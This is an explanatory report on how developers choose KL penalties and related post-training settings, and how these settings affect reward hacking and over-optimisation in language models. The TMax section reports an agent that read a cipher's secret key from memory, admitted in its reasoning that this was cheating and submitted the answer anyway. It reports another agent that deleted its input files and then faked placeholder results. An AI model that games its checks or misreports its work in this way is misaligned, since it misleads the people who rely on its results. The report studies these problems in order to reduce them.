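# Choosing KL penalties, reward-model regularisation and other safety-relevant training settings

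## What are these settings, and why do they matter for safety?

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. First they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so they train it further to follow instructions and meet some standard of conduct. This second stage, called post-training, usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-reward responses more likely.

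Training determines a model's billions of weights, but developers choose a much smaller group of numbers called hyperparameters, or simply settings. These determine how heavily to penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, how to weigh one reward against another, and when to stop training. They matter for safety because the reward is usually only a stand-in for what the developers want. A scoring procedure that mostly favours helpful answers may also favour long, flattering or falsely confident ones, and reinforcement learning is good at exploiting such flaws. How much of that behaviour ends up in the finished model depends partly on the settings.

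### The training pipeline

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the text-completion model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. Hired labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

The labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The developers used these rankings to train another network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single numerical score. Under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the gap between two responses' scores represents the log-odds that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that they would, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance.

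Reinforcement learning is the last step. The fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and the algorithm adjusted the model towards higher scores. The model being trained is called the policy. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model served as the reference policy, and the developers penalised the policy for moving away from it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes newer pipelines with many rounds of training. These often include reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer, replaces the reward model. The training loop is otherwise the same, though many recent recipes of this kind omit the KL penalty for drifting from the reference model.

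### The KL penalty

In the reinforcement-learning step, developers train the policy π to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

To calculate the KL divergence, we divide each possible response's new probability by its old one and take the natural logarithm. We then average these values, weighting each response by how often the policy now produces it. The result is measured in nats.

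Suppose a prompt allows only two answers, yes and no, and the reference policy gives each 50% of the time. A policy that answers yes 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the reference policy instead answers yes only 1% of the time and training raises this to 50%, the divergence is about 1.61 nats, even though the probability shifts only slightly more (49 percentage points rather than 40). The penalty rises most steeply when the policy starts giving responses that the reference policy almost never gave. Real prompts allow too many possible responses to sum over, so trainers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy and comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them.

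*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied this penalised reward to language models trained on human judgments. The penalty was meant to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid, and to encourage variety. In the writing-style tasks, raters judged only the style of a passage, so the tasks also relied on the penalty to keep the passage coherent and on topic.

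Another reason to use a KL penalty applies even if the reward is perfect. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. A model that has collapsed in this way no longer gives varied responses, and its probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty.

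### What β does to a rare flaw

The penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Dividing the objective by −β and rearranging turns it into the KL divergence between π and this distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals this distribution. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

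Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy produces a good answer with probability 0.70, a poor answer with probability 0.29, and an exploit with probability 0.01. The exploit is an answer that the reward model overrates because of a flaw in what it learned. The good answer has a reward of 1, the poor answer 0, and the exploit 3.

At β = 1, the three unnormalised weights are 0.70 × e¹ = 1.90, 0.29 × e⁰ = 0.29 and 0.01 × e³ = 0.20. They sum to 2.39, so the exploit's share is 0.20/2.39, or about 8%. The table repeats this calculation for smaller values of β. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the gold reward is a better measure of what the developers want. For the gold column, we assume that the exploit is really worth 0 and that the other two rewards are correct.

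| Policy | Good answer | Poor answer | Exploit | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| β = 1 | 79% | 12% | 8% | 0.17 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| β = 0.5 | 54% | 3% | 42% | 1.39 | 1.82 | 0.54 |
| β = 0.25 | 2% | under 0.1% | 98% | 4.40 | 2.95 | 0.02 |

Halving β twice raises the exploit's share from one response in twelve to nearly all of them. The change is abrupt because β sits inside an exponential, so each halving squares the factor by which the exploit gains on the good answer, from about 7 to 55 to 3,000. The exploit becomes more common than the good answer once β falls below roughly 0.47. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see it improve steadily as β fell and would pick the worst row.

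Between β = 1 and β = 0.25, the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls. This is over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy may score just as well on new prompts, because the fault is in the proxy reward. Reward hacking is the behaviour of scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that over-optimisation also occurs in real training, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges.

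However, a large β is not always the safe choice. At β = 2, the exploit's share falls to 3%, but the poor answer's share is still 19%, because the penalty preserves the reference policy's faults as well as its strengths. If the poor answer were harmful advice, the stronger penalty would preserve more of it.

A value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's outputs, which at least gives β a fixed unit.

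The example is also idealised because real training moves towards this optimum but may not reach it. For instance, a policy that never produces the exploit during training gets no reward for it.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

With real language there are far too many possible responses to calculate Z, so developers approach the optimum in small steps. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples a batch of responses, estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than an additional network, the value function, predicted, and raises or lowers the probabilities of their tokens to match. PPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further in the favoured direction once it has moved by more than a set fraction in that update. Clipping limits the size of each update, while β limits the total distance from the reference policy,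 which can still grow large over many small updates.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each by the difference between its reward and the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. PPO implementations traditionally subtract the KL penalty from the reward. The standard form of GRPO, as Lambert describes it, instead adds the penalty directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

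Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same β but trains no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of that policy, as β × ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using an ordinary classification loss and no sampling during training. β still governs how far a preference of a given strength justifies moving from the reference policy. Over-optimisation also remains a risk. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same rise-and-fall curve to DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward.

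### The other settings

β acts on whatever reward it is given, so the settings that shape the reward matter as well. One group concerns the regularisation of the reward model, meaning any measure that stops it from fitting its training comparisons too closely. Ouyang and colleagues found that if they simply shuffled all their comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Grouping the comparisons from each prompt into one batch element cured this.

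Training often uses several rewards, and someone has to choose their weights. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), for example, combines the outputs of separate style classifiers into one reward. InstructGPT used a related coefficient, γ, to weight an extra term that rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. The developers added it because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on some public language benchmarks.

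Developers can also choose a target KL divergence and adjust β during training to reach it, instead of fixing β. Ziegler and colleagues did this for some experiments after noticing that runs with the same β but different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's randomness) sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences.

The right size for such a KL budget depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. In the simplified mathematical model of Aouad and colleagues, the attainable gain in gold reward grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. The budget should therefore grow only with that logarithm. Ten times as much preference data would justify about 2.3 extra nats, a small increase for a large labelling cost.

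The last setting is when to stop training. A policy usually drifts further as training continues, so ending a run early can also limit drift. Developers can also save intermediate copies of the model and choose among them. Lambert says that the team behind Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, preferred a copy with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores to the copies that did best on chat benchmarks with an AI judge.

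### Why the choice is hard

The formula for the best policy shows the consequences of a given β once every reward is known, but not which β to choose. Korbak and colleagues concede that their theory offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters. That leaves trial and error, and each trial is a training run. Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, comparing just four learning rates (the size of each weight update) in supervised fine-tuning took 256 processors per candidate for 36 hours, about 37,000 processor-hours in all. The first version's reinforcement learning then took around five days, and an improved version needed another three weeks. Few teams have the resources to repeat runs of that size across many closely spaced settings.

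The more serious difficulty, at least for safety, is that developers rarely measure what they care about. Aouad and colleagues describe the gold reward as "never observed", and experiments that do have one use a larger reward model as a substitute. InstructGPT's developers could not measure honesty directly, so they tested whether the model's statements were true. They first asked labellers to mark potentially harmful outputs, but this required too much speculation about how people would use the text, so they switched to narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content. They also told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A setting that raised the training reward could therefore lower the evaluation result even if the algorithm worked correctly.

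Without a direct measure, developers sometimes use KL divergence as a warning sign. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting* discarded every run that ended above a KL of 20, because its developers had found that high values went with repetitive reward hacking. Human ratings are better evidence, but they can miss the same problems as the reward model when the same people supply both the ratings and the reward model's training labels. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. Copying is an easy way to be accurate and is easy for a hurried labeller to check. The researchers suspected that the models might be exploiting this, and more ratings from the same labellers would not have settled the matter.

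## What values do developers use, and how did they choose them?

Most published values of the KL coefficient β lie between 0.001 and 0.05, and since 2025 many recipes have set it to zero. Developers usually explain why they use a penalty or why they dropped it, but rarely why they chose a particular value. A few compared different values, while others reused one from an earlier paper or listed one in their training details without explanation.

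### Values used with learned reward models

OpenAI's 2019 experiments, by Ziegler and colleagues, did not share a single β, because in some runs a controller adjusted it to reach a target KL divergence. Ouyang and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.02 for InstructGPT. They compared several values and got the best results between 0.01 and 0.02. They also tried 2.0, a hundred times their final choice, but it did not prevent the drop in benchmark scores that led them to add the pretraining term.

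Anthropic used a much weaker penalty in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the coefficient to 0.001. The KL divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by at most about 0.1. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to a 52% to 48% preference. The researchers wrote that the penalty might be unnecessary.

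In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.01 for Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat models and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter ones. They wanted the penalty to stabilise training and to prevent policies that got high scores from the reward model but not from human raters. They also rescaled the reward model's scores to balance them against the penalty. Neither the penalty's purpose nor the rescaling explains why the larger models needed half the coefficient.

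### DeepSeek's values, and how strong they are

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which set the KL coefficient β to 0.04 without giving a reason. The value has still become a point of reference. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites it as typical of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although DeepSeekMath's own GRPO runs used a learned reward model.

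DeepSeek did use automatic checks to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model built with reinforcement learning and no prior supervised fine-tuning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It lowered β to 0.001, again without giving a reason, and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer measured drift from the original model.

These coefficients do little to restrain a model. Suppose it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Raising its success rate to nearly 100% requires about ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, of KL divergence. At β = 0.04 the penalty for that change is 0.28, well below the gain in reward, and at β = 0.001 it is 0.007. At β = 1 the penalty would be 6.9, and the best policy would raise the success rate only from 0.1% to about 0.27%, so it makes sense that *RL Can Only Reinforce What It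 Sees Succeed* treats β = 1 as a stress test.

The same penalties apply to a rare answer that the checker wrongly accepts. A coefficient of 0.04 may slow the policy's move towards such an answer, but the gain in reward still exceeds the penalty. GRPO usually divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the penalty further. With rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the weight of the reward.

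### Why many recipes dropped the penalty

Some developers remove the KL penalty entirely. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known argument for doing so in *DAPO*, an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They argued that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason at length, so penalising that movement serves no purpose. The Chinese company Zhipu also left out the KL term when training *GLM-4.5* (2025), but gave no reason.

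The Allen Institute for AI also dropped the KL penalty in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its researchers cited common practice and said that removing the penalty allowed freer updates without causing over-optimisation or unstable training. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a post-training course that the stated purpose for *GLM-5* (2026) was "to accelerate RL improvement". Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation, because the run does not need a reference model.

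A policy can remain fairly close to its starting point even at β = 0. Lambert shows a run on OLMo-2-7B, an earlier Allen Institute model, in which the reward climbed over about a million responses while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated without growing sharply. Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own samples, which seems to favour solutions near the original model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, whose work Lambert summarises, found that of the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those with a low KL divergence from the base model. This is reassuring about forgotten skills but less so about reward hacking, because the nearest high-scoring solution could itself be an exploit.

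The case for β = 0 therefore depends heavily on the quality of the reward. Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, which is plausible for a mathematics problem with a known answer. But developers have also dropped the penalty where the reward is a rougher proxy. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland rewarded question-answering models for word overlap between their answers to paraphrases of the same question. On short factual questions, they also rewarded accuracy and used no KL penalty. Without the accuracy reward, a model could score well by repeating one generic answer.

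Training with a learned reward model does not always include a KL penalty either. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, omitted the penalty and instead added a reward bonus to hedge against errors in the reward model. They used KL divergence only to measure drift and to set the size of the hedge. Their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Because the bonus replaced the penalty, the result does not support setting β to zero without a substitute.

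### The TMax test

Published comparisons of training runs with and without the penalty are rare. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes one. It presents an open recipe for training agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The main model started from Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, and automatic tests scored its work on each task.

Training runs often collapsed after 300 steps. The researchers tried a small KL penalty, which made the collapses less severe but lowered the overall reward. It also helped to sample 32 attempts per task instead of 8, compute the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, and replace GRPO with a variant called DPPO. The final recipe uses these three changes and no KL penalty (β = 0).

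This is thin evidence for a general rule. Ivison and colleagues describe the comparison in one sentence, without giving the coefficient they tried or the size of the drop in training reward. Training reward is also a doubtful measure here. When they later had another AI model audit their original 14,601 tasks, it judged that 76% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and that another 11% leaked the answer. Lower reward on such tasks may mean that the model learned less, or it may mean that the model exploited fewer faulty tests. The researchers repaired or removed most of the faulty tasks for a later version of the dataset, but they don't report repeating the KL comparison on it.

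A light check of the trained model found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the agent was supposed to attack a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program's memory. It described this as cheating in its reasoning but submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then created placeholder files and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. There was no matching check of a model trained with the penalty, so it is unclear whether β = 0 contributed.

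The table sets these recipes side by side.

| Recipe | Main source of reward | β | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Reward model | 0.02 | Compared several values |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Reward model | 0.001 | No comparison reported; penalty thought possibly unnecessary |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Reward model | 0.01 or 0.005 | Reason for a penalty, but not for the numbers |
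| DeepSeekMath (2024) | Reward model | 0.04 | None given |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Automatic checks | 0.001 | None given |
| DAPO (2025) | Automatic checks | 0 | Argued that reasoning requires large drift |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | Mostly automatic checks | 0 | None given |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Mostly automatic checks | 0 | Common practice, and no harm observed |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Mostly automatic checks | 0 | Faster improvement |
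| TMax (2026) | Automatic checks | 0 | Compared with a small penalty |

Only InstructGPT and TMax describe choosing their values by comparing alternatives, and neither choice was based on a measure of harmful behaviour.

### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

TMax's instability came mainly from a mismatch between the token probabilities computed during generation and those computed during training, and had little to do with distance from the original model. PPO and GRPO updates use each token's probability under the policy that generated it. In large training runs, one group of processors generates responses while another updates the weights, so a response may come from a copy of the model that is several updates old. The two groups also run different software, which can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. If the probabilities differ too much, the updates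 push the model in the wrong direction.

Long tasks make this worse. Ivison and colleagues saw more instability when an agent took more than ten turns, and none in pilot runs with fewer than five. Lambert, a co-author of the TMax paper, concludes that drift from the sampling policy has replaced drift from the initial model as the main technical problem for agents that use tools.

DPPO deals with this drift by dropping the gradient from any generated token whose probability differs too much between the sampling policy and the policy in training. TMax sets the limit at an absolute difference of 0.1. A token whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75 exceeds this limit, even though the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.83, is within the 20% band that PPO commonly allows. If a token's probability triples from 0.001 to 0.003, the ratio is far outside PPO's band, but DPPO keeps the token because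 the difference is only 0.002. According to Lambert, GLM-5 uses a masking method called IcePop for the same purpose.

Because the sampling policy is updated along with the model, these limits, like PPO's clipping, restrict each step but not the total drift. They stabilise training but are a poor substitute for the KL penalty as a safeguard. Suppose an exploit starts at 1% of responses and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.1. The KL divergence between consecutive rounds never exceeds about 0.0012 nats, which is small enough to pass almost any check. After 50 rounds the exploit makes up 54% of responses, and the divergence from the original model is about 1.8 nats. A KL penalty measured against a frozen reference policy would apply to all of that drift, though at β = 0.04 the penalty would be only 0.07.

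### Do Kimi's models use a KL penalty?

The difference between a frozen and a moving reference explains a disagreement over Kimi, the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lambert says the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy, but *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a "Kimi" loss that includes the log of the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the current policy's. Moonshot's own publications mostly reconcile the two accounts.

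For Kimi k1.5, released in January 2025, Moonshot included a KL term in the training objective. The term measured divergence from the model at the start of each training iteration, so the reference changed with each iteration. Moonshot kept this approach for K2 that July, using a squared loss that contains the log-ratio of the current policy to the sampling policy. It also added a separate term for imitating hand-picked examples, to prevent the model from forgetting them.

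The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) sets out the next version. For every token, the objective subtracts

τ × (ln[π(token) / π_old(token)])²

where π_old is the policy that generated the response and τ sets the strength of the penalty. For small changes, the average of this squared log-ratio is about twice the KL divergence. If a model moves from a 50% to a 55% chance of answering yes, for example, the squared term averages 0.0101 and the KL divergence is 0.0050. K2.5 therefore has something very close to a KL penalty, but towards the sampling policy and not towards a frozen copy of the original model.

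K2.5 also masks tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a set interval, which Moonshot found essential for stable training on long tasks with tools. The β in the K2.5 objective is one end of that interval, not a KL coefficient.

It is less clear what objective K3, released in July 2026, uses. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning but doesn't describe the objective, so the remaining source is Lambert's statement. That statement also covers K2.5, where it is right about the frozen reference but omits the squared penalty on drift from the sampling policy. K3 probably has no frozen reference either, but it may well have kept a penalty on drift.

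### Library defaults

Many teams never choose β, because their training software comes with a default value. In Hugging Face's TRL library, the defaults have changed with common practice. Version 0.11.4 had an adaptive controller like the one from 2019, but Lambert notes that the maintainers have since deleted it. When they added GRPO in version 0.14, they set β to 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath. Later versions set it to 0, and their documentation cites studies in which the KL term proved unnecessary. TRL's default for DPO is 0.1, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

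The Allen Institute's training code, open-instruct, had a fixed default KL coefficient (β) of 0.05 when Lambert described it in 2026. The institute's researchers built TMax on that code but set β to 0, so even a library's developers may not use its default for their main results.

Thinking Machines offers a model-training service called Tinker and explains its settings in *Tutorial 402*, an undated guide whose example model came out in 2026. The guide gives a default KL penalty coefficient of 0 but recommends starting at 0.05, because training without regularisation can cause reward hacking, forgetting and repetitive output. It describes 0.01 as light and 0.1 or more as strong, but reports no experiments to support these labels. The same coefficient can have a different effect in another library, depending on how the code scales the reward and applies the penalty.

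Thinking Machines then advises users to adjust the settings "based on reward curves". This is reasonable for finding a run that learns quickly but risky for safety, because over-optimisation also produces a rising reward curve.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have disclosed

The Anthropic and OpenAI figures in the table date from 2022 and describe models that both companies have long since replaced. OpenAI then withheld details of the training method from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, describes a KL term towards the fine-tuned starting model but gives no coefficient.

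These papers contain little information about the settings used to train current Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Outsiders cannot infer from them whether the developers used a penalty for diverging from a frozen reference model, a limit on drift from the sampling policy, both or neither. One developer's settings are also an unreliable guide to another's. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both used PPO with a learned reward model, but their KL coefficients differed by a factor of 20.

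## Does a KL penalty stop a model from exploiting its reward?

A KL penalty can reduce reward hacking, sometimes greatly, but does not reliably prevent it. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference policy, so it penalises a move towards an exploit as much as an equally large move towards better answers. In experiments, the penalty prevented collapse in some training runs, worked no better than early stopping in others, and in at least one case made the model clearly worse at its task.

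### When the gold reward starts to fall

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Researchers at OpenAI took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used PPO to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

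The researchers fitted the rise and fall of the gold reward with this formula:

gold reward = d × (a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the gold reward is measured from its starting level. The constants a and b are fitted to the data. Roughly, a reflects how quickly the gold reward improves, and b reflects how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it.

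To find the peak, we differentiate with respect to d, which gives a − b ln d − b, and set the result to zero. This gives ln d = a/b − 1, so the gold reward peaks at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the KL divergence there is the square of this number. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, or about 20 nats. If b = 0.5, it is at d = 2.72, or about 7 nats. A reward model that is only slightly worse by this measure therefore calls for stopping at about a third of the distance.

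The table uses the same formula to compare the two reward models at several distances.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, b = 0.4 | Gold reward, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 1.63 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) | 1.12 |
| 55 | 1.48 | 0 |
| 148 | 0 | −3.05 |

Stopping too late loses more of the available gain than stopping too early. If the peak is at 20 nats, a developer who stops at 7.4 loses 9% of the gain. If the peak is at 7.4 nats, stopping at 20 loses 18%, and stopping at 55 loses all of it.

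In OpenAI's experiments, *a* stayed nearly constant across reward models of different sizes, while *b* fell as they grew. Policies could therefore be optimised further against larger reward models before gold reward began to fall. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold rewards at almost the same KL divergence. A limit on KL divergence that suits one reward model may therefore be badly wrong for its replacement, even if the policy has not changed.

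The training algorithm also affects where the peak falls. Wang and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in 2026, averaging five seeds and using no KL penalty. Their policy had half a billion parameters, and their proxy agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7% of comparisons. The gold reward peaked at about 27 nats with PPO and 39 nats with GRPO.

### How much can change within a KL limit?

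These are large distances. If the reference policy gives a response with probability p, a policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the reference. At 20 nats, a policy could always give a kind of response that the reference policy gave once in 485 million attempts. The peak in average gold reward is therefore a poor guide to whether rare, harmful behaviour is possible.

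A KL limit gives a strong guarantee only when it is very small. Pinsker's inequality shows that the probability of any kind of response can change by at most √(KL/2). This is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats but 100 percentage points at 2 nats, where the bound no longer rules anything out.

The same KL divergence can also represent very different amounts of optimisation. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so even choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives at most about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and before over-optimisation occurred. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that a small, well-targeted change could substantially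 alter behaviour while adding little KL divergence, and that other changes could increase KL divergence without affecting the reward.

Wang and colleagues' results show the same problem within reinforcement learning. Their method, which hedges against reward errors by guarding against the worst plausible regret, reached its peak gold reward of 1.43 at a KL distance of 32 nats. A more pessimistic method, which guards against the worst plausible reward, peaked at 33 nats with a gold reward of only 0.79. A developer could not tell which model was better from the KL distance alone.

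### Is the penalty just a form of early stopping?

OpenAI trained most of these policies without a KL penalty, then ran a separate experiment with several values of β. For a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. A larger β only made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, which had much the same effect as stopping an unpenalised run earlier.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. On these results, a developer could get the same benefit by setting β to zero and saving a copy of the model at the right moment. Without a gold reward, it is hard to know when that moment is, and choosing β is hard for the same reason.

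The researchers cautioned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to other hyperparameters, and they had mostly used default PPO settings. PPO's clipping also slows drift from the original model. The researchers did not know why this indirect effect seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit in a later experiment. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and later judged the trained models' answers against reference answers. The researchers tried several values of β and stopped runs early based on their win rate during training.

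The best KL penalty raised the 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 44.2% without any regularisation to 52.8%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the penalty raised the win rate from 21.7% to 27.6%. The unpenalised runs also had early stopping, so the penalty should have added little if it worked only as early stopping.

The two experiments are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used PPO and compared policies at equal KL divergence, while Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO and compared the best policy from each method. Still, the later result is a good reason not to treat the early-stopping finding as a general rule.

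### Moving the reference policy

Developers can also replace the reference policy with the latest policy at intervals, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. This is called a reference reset.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts for the model to summarise. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold judgments. They compared GRPO with a fixed reference against GRPO with a reset, usually every 200 training steps. For the two Pythia models, they tried four to six values of β with the fixed reference. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference summary.

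| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 percentage points and made almost no difference to the fourth. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one without them.

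In theory, resets should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. At the optimum, each stage multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. After k stages the total factor is exp(kr/β), which is the factor for a single stage with coefficient β/k. Five stages at β = 0.3 therefore have the same optimum as one long stage at β = 0.06.

Ackermann and colleagues ran this comparison with Pythia 1B. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. None of the fixed values of β they tried reached as high a gold reward. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β in stages, to β/2, β/3 and so on. This did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

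The formula for the best policy therefore leaves out the path that training takes. Two runs with the same optimum and similar proxy rewards can produce models of different quality because they took different paths. In this experiment, a search over β alone would have missed the better model.

However, resets have a safety drawback, because any exploit the policy has already learned becomes part of the new reference, and the penalty then helps to preserve it. In the TL;DR experiments, resets still improved average summary quality overall, but the experiments did not test whether resets preserve rare harmful behaviour.

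### Penalising steep rewards instead of distance

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work because they lead the policy to flatter regions of the reward. Just after a reset, the gradient (how steeply the reward rises as the policy changes) became large and the reward climbed. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank with further training. The reward model also became more accurate on the policy's responses, as judged by the gold model.

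Their reason is that similar responses should usually have similar true rewards. If adding a stray bracket to an answer greatly raises its score, the score is probably wrong. A policy that relies on such a trick would lose much of its reward if its behaviour changed slightly. A policy that keeps most of its reward under small changes is less likely to be relying on this kind of error.

This suggests penalising steepness directly. Gradient regularisation does so by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective, which leaves the policy free to move far from its starting point. The algorithm estimates the correction by calculating the gradient, shifting the weights very slightly along it, and calculating it again on the same responses. In one set of experiments, this increased the time for each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses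 took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose only slightly.

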